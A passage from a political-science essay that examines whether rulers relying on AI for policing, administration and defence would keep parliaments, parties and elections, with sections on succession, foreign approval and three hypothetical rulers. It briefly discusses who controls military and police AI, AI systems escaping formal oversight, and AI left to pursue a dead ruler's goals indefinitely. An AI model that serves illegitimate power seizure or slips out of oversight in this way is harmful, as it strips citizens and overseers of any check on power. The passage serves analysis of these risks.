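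The ruler might need less of this information. A government that relies on farmers to grow food and officials to collect taxes has to know what they will put up with. If machines did both jobs, the ruler would mainly need to know who could sabotage the machines. There would also be less bargaining in legislatures. Chinese ministries now use deputies to show how much support a policy has, but if AI systems took over the ministries' work and all answered to one person, there would be fewer rival interests to reveal.

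### Strength and foreign approval

An election can show ministers and generals that a ruler controls the country. If he commands a large automated force that everyone has seen at work, he needs this display less. The election would also prove less, because bringing every citizen to the polls shows that officials obey the government, and that hardly matters if the government no longer relies on them.

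But rivals must believe that the machines work and obey the ruler. A parade of drones does not show whether someone else could command them. A ruler whose software comes from a foreign company, or from engineers he recently dismissed, might still want to show that people support him.

The same technology could make it harder to use elections for this purpose. As in the election model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a win persuades opponents only if they think the ruler could have lost. If everyone believes he can falsify any count or video, his win persuades no one. To keep elections useful, he would have to leave part of the count outside his control, and he has less reason to accept that risk if machines already protect him.

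Even if he replaces his soldiers with AI, a ruler who needs foreign loans, export markets or spare parts still has a reason to hold elections if foreign governments ask for them. This prediction has better evidence than most about AI, because many African rulers legalised opposition parties after 1990, when they badly needed foreign money. But foreign governments now press less hard for elections, and a ruler with his own large AI industry might not need their money.

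AI could also create a new kind of foreign influence. Forethought recommends that AI companies' contracts forbid governments from using AI to seize power illegally, and notes that a government cannot change such terms on its own. A foreign supplier that could switch off a ruler's AI systems might act as an outside enforcer, which dictatorships usually lack. But the supplier's own government is just as likely to use this influence to get cheap minerals or a military base, and ignore the parliament.

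### Succession

A ruler with AI would still grow old and need a successor. Egorov and Sonin point out that ageing leaders in Egypt, Tunisia, Yemen and Libya went years without giving any power to a chosen successor, and that their succession plans failed. Hereditary monarchy is one solution, besides an established ruling party. A study of Danish monarchs between 935 and 1849 found fewer coups once succession became automatic and hereditary.

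Naming an heir is dangerous because he may try to take power early, which Meng and colleagues call the "crown prince effect". An ordinary dictator's heir needs time to win over officers and officials, and the ruler may notice. An heir to an automated state might need only the right to command its systems. If the ruler gives him this right in advance, the heir can use it immediately, but if the ruler keeps it to himself, he may leave nobody able to take over when he dies.

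A party or family council could hold the right in trust and transfer it when the ruler dies. But its members could also transfer it earlier, for example by declaring him too ill to rule, so he would again depend on people who could remove him. Succession is therefore the strongest reason for even a ruler who relies heavily on AI to keep a working institution, if he cares what happens after his death. Some rulers may not care, and Forethought suggests that others might leave AI systems to pursue the rulers' goals indefinitely.

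### The cost of an empty institution

An institution can outlast its original purpose because it is cheap to keep and risky to close. If a ruler closed parliament, everyone would hear of it at once, as they would of a cancelled election. Suppose the parliament costs 1 a year in salaries and buildings, and closing it carries a 2 percent risk of an uprising that would cost the ruler 1,000. The expected cost of closing it is 20, so it would have to stay closed for more than twenty years before the savings exceeded that cost.

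If AI reduced the risk to 0.05 percent, the expected cost would be only 0.5, and the ruler would save money within a year. So the argument that rulers will keep institutions out of caution also depends on people being able to threaten those rulers. Kuwait, Qatar and the Sahel juntas show that some rulers already consider the risk acceptable, even without AI.

An empty institution is not completely safe either, since people may start to use it again. Soviet voters did so in 1989, when officials moved the ballot box and added booths. Treisman, cited by Egorov and Sonin, found that rulers brought about more than two-thirds of democratisations since 1800 by mistake, for example by agreeing to an election. A cautious ruler would therefore probably keep an institution's building and title but remove its power to question ministers, reject budgets or choose his successor. He can do this gradually,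 and no single step is as conspicuous as closing the institution.

### Three rulers

How much a ruler would keep depends on how many people he still needs. The following three cases are simplified, and only the first resembles a ruler who exists today:

| Whom the ruler depends on | Ruling party | Legislature | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many officers, officials and taxpayers | Still offers real careers | Still bargains, but over fewer matters | Continue where they are already established, under tight control |
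| A few technicians | Vets technicians and helps with succession | Provides posts, while a small council controls the AI systems | Continue mainly for foreign approval |
| Almost nobody | Useful only for succession | Ceremonial, or closed | Ceremonial, or abolished |

The first ruler uses AI to watch citizens and guard his palace, but people still command most of the troops and pay most of the taxes, so he has the same reasons as earlier dictators to offer careers and listen to complaints. He would probably start by cutting concessions to groups whose work machines can already do. China is the closest example, since it combines extensive surveillance with working congresses. Under Xi, the party has narrowed what deputies can do, but there is no evidence that better surveillance was the reason.

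The second ruler has automated most policing and administration but relies on a few dozen engineers to maintain the systems. He might give five of them electronic keys and require three of the five to approve any change in whom the machines obey. No single engineer could then overthrow him, and he could not easily strip the engineers of their influence as long as they held the keys and he could not change the rules alone. This would be power-sharing in the full sense, but it would take place in a committee few citizens had heard of, and the national parliament could go on meeting without any part in it.

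He would also try to make the engineers easier to replace. In the selectorate example, a ruler who needed two people kept 495 when he could choose from a hundred, but only 333 when just four were qualified. He could train more engineers, set up competing teams or have AI systems maintain each other. If he succeeded, the committee would lose its power the same way the generals did.

The third ruler can feed, police and defend the country with almost no human help. Citizens might still live well, but only because he chose to be generous, and they could do nothing if he stopped. He might keep an assembly to impress foreigners, to continue a tradition or because he enjoyed the applause. Theories of dictatorship are little help in predicting his choice, because they explain how rulers respond to pressure from other people, and he faces hardly any.

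### What observers can learn from a parliament

All three rulers might have a parliament that meets on schedule, passes laws and publishes its votes, so having one is weak evidence that a ruler shares power. This was already true before AI, since nearly all dictatorships have a legislature. But a parliament would become more misleading if rulers needed fewer people and kept the old institutions anyway.

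Observers should ask whether anyone in the institution can still punish the ruler for breaking a promise. Members might do this by blocking a budget, removing a minister, calling a strike, ordering troops to stay in barracks or moving a valuable company abroad. The number of members who criticise the government matters less, because a ruler who fears no one can tolerate criticism.

A harmonious parliament is particularly hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues point out that when the threat of force keeps a deal in place, nobody needs to carry out the threat, so observers don't see it. The members may be quiet because the ruler keeps his promises to them, or because they can no longer do anything if he breaks them. Disagreements are better evidence that a parliament has some power, as when Vietnam's delegates rejected the high-speed railway or Kuwait's emir suspended his parliament.

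Observers would also have to look at something political scientists do not usually count as an institution: who can change the instructions of police and military AI systems, whether that takes one person or several, and whether the others could refuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or military targeting in countries ranging from the United States to China. It found that centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. It also describes "symbolic safeguards", accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces. A parliamentary committee on AI would be a symbolic safeguard if it could read reports about a system but could not stop its funding or switch it off.

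Much of this would be secret, so observers may have to rely on indirect signs, such as how much government revenue comes from taxes on people's work, how many soldiers and police the state employs, and whether ministers who fall out with the ruler keep their posts. A fall in the first two would not prove that the ruler no longer depended on other people, since he may now depend on a few engineers or a foreign supplier. But if he needed far fewer people to raise revenue and use force while parliament's formal powers stayed the same, observers would have good reason to doubt that those powers still protected anyone.
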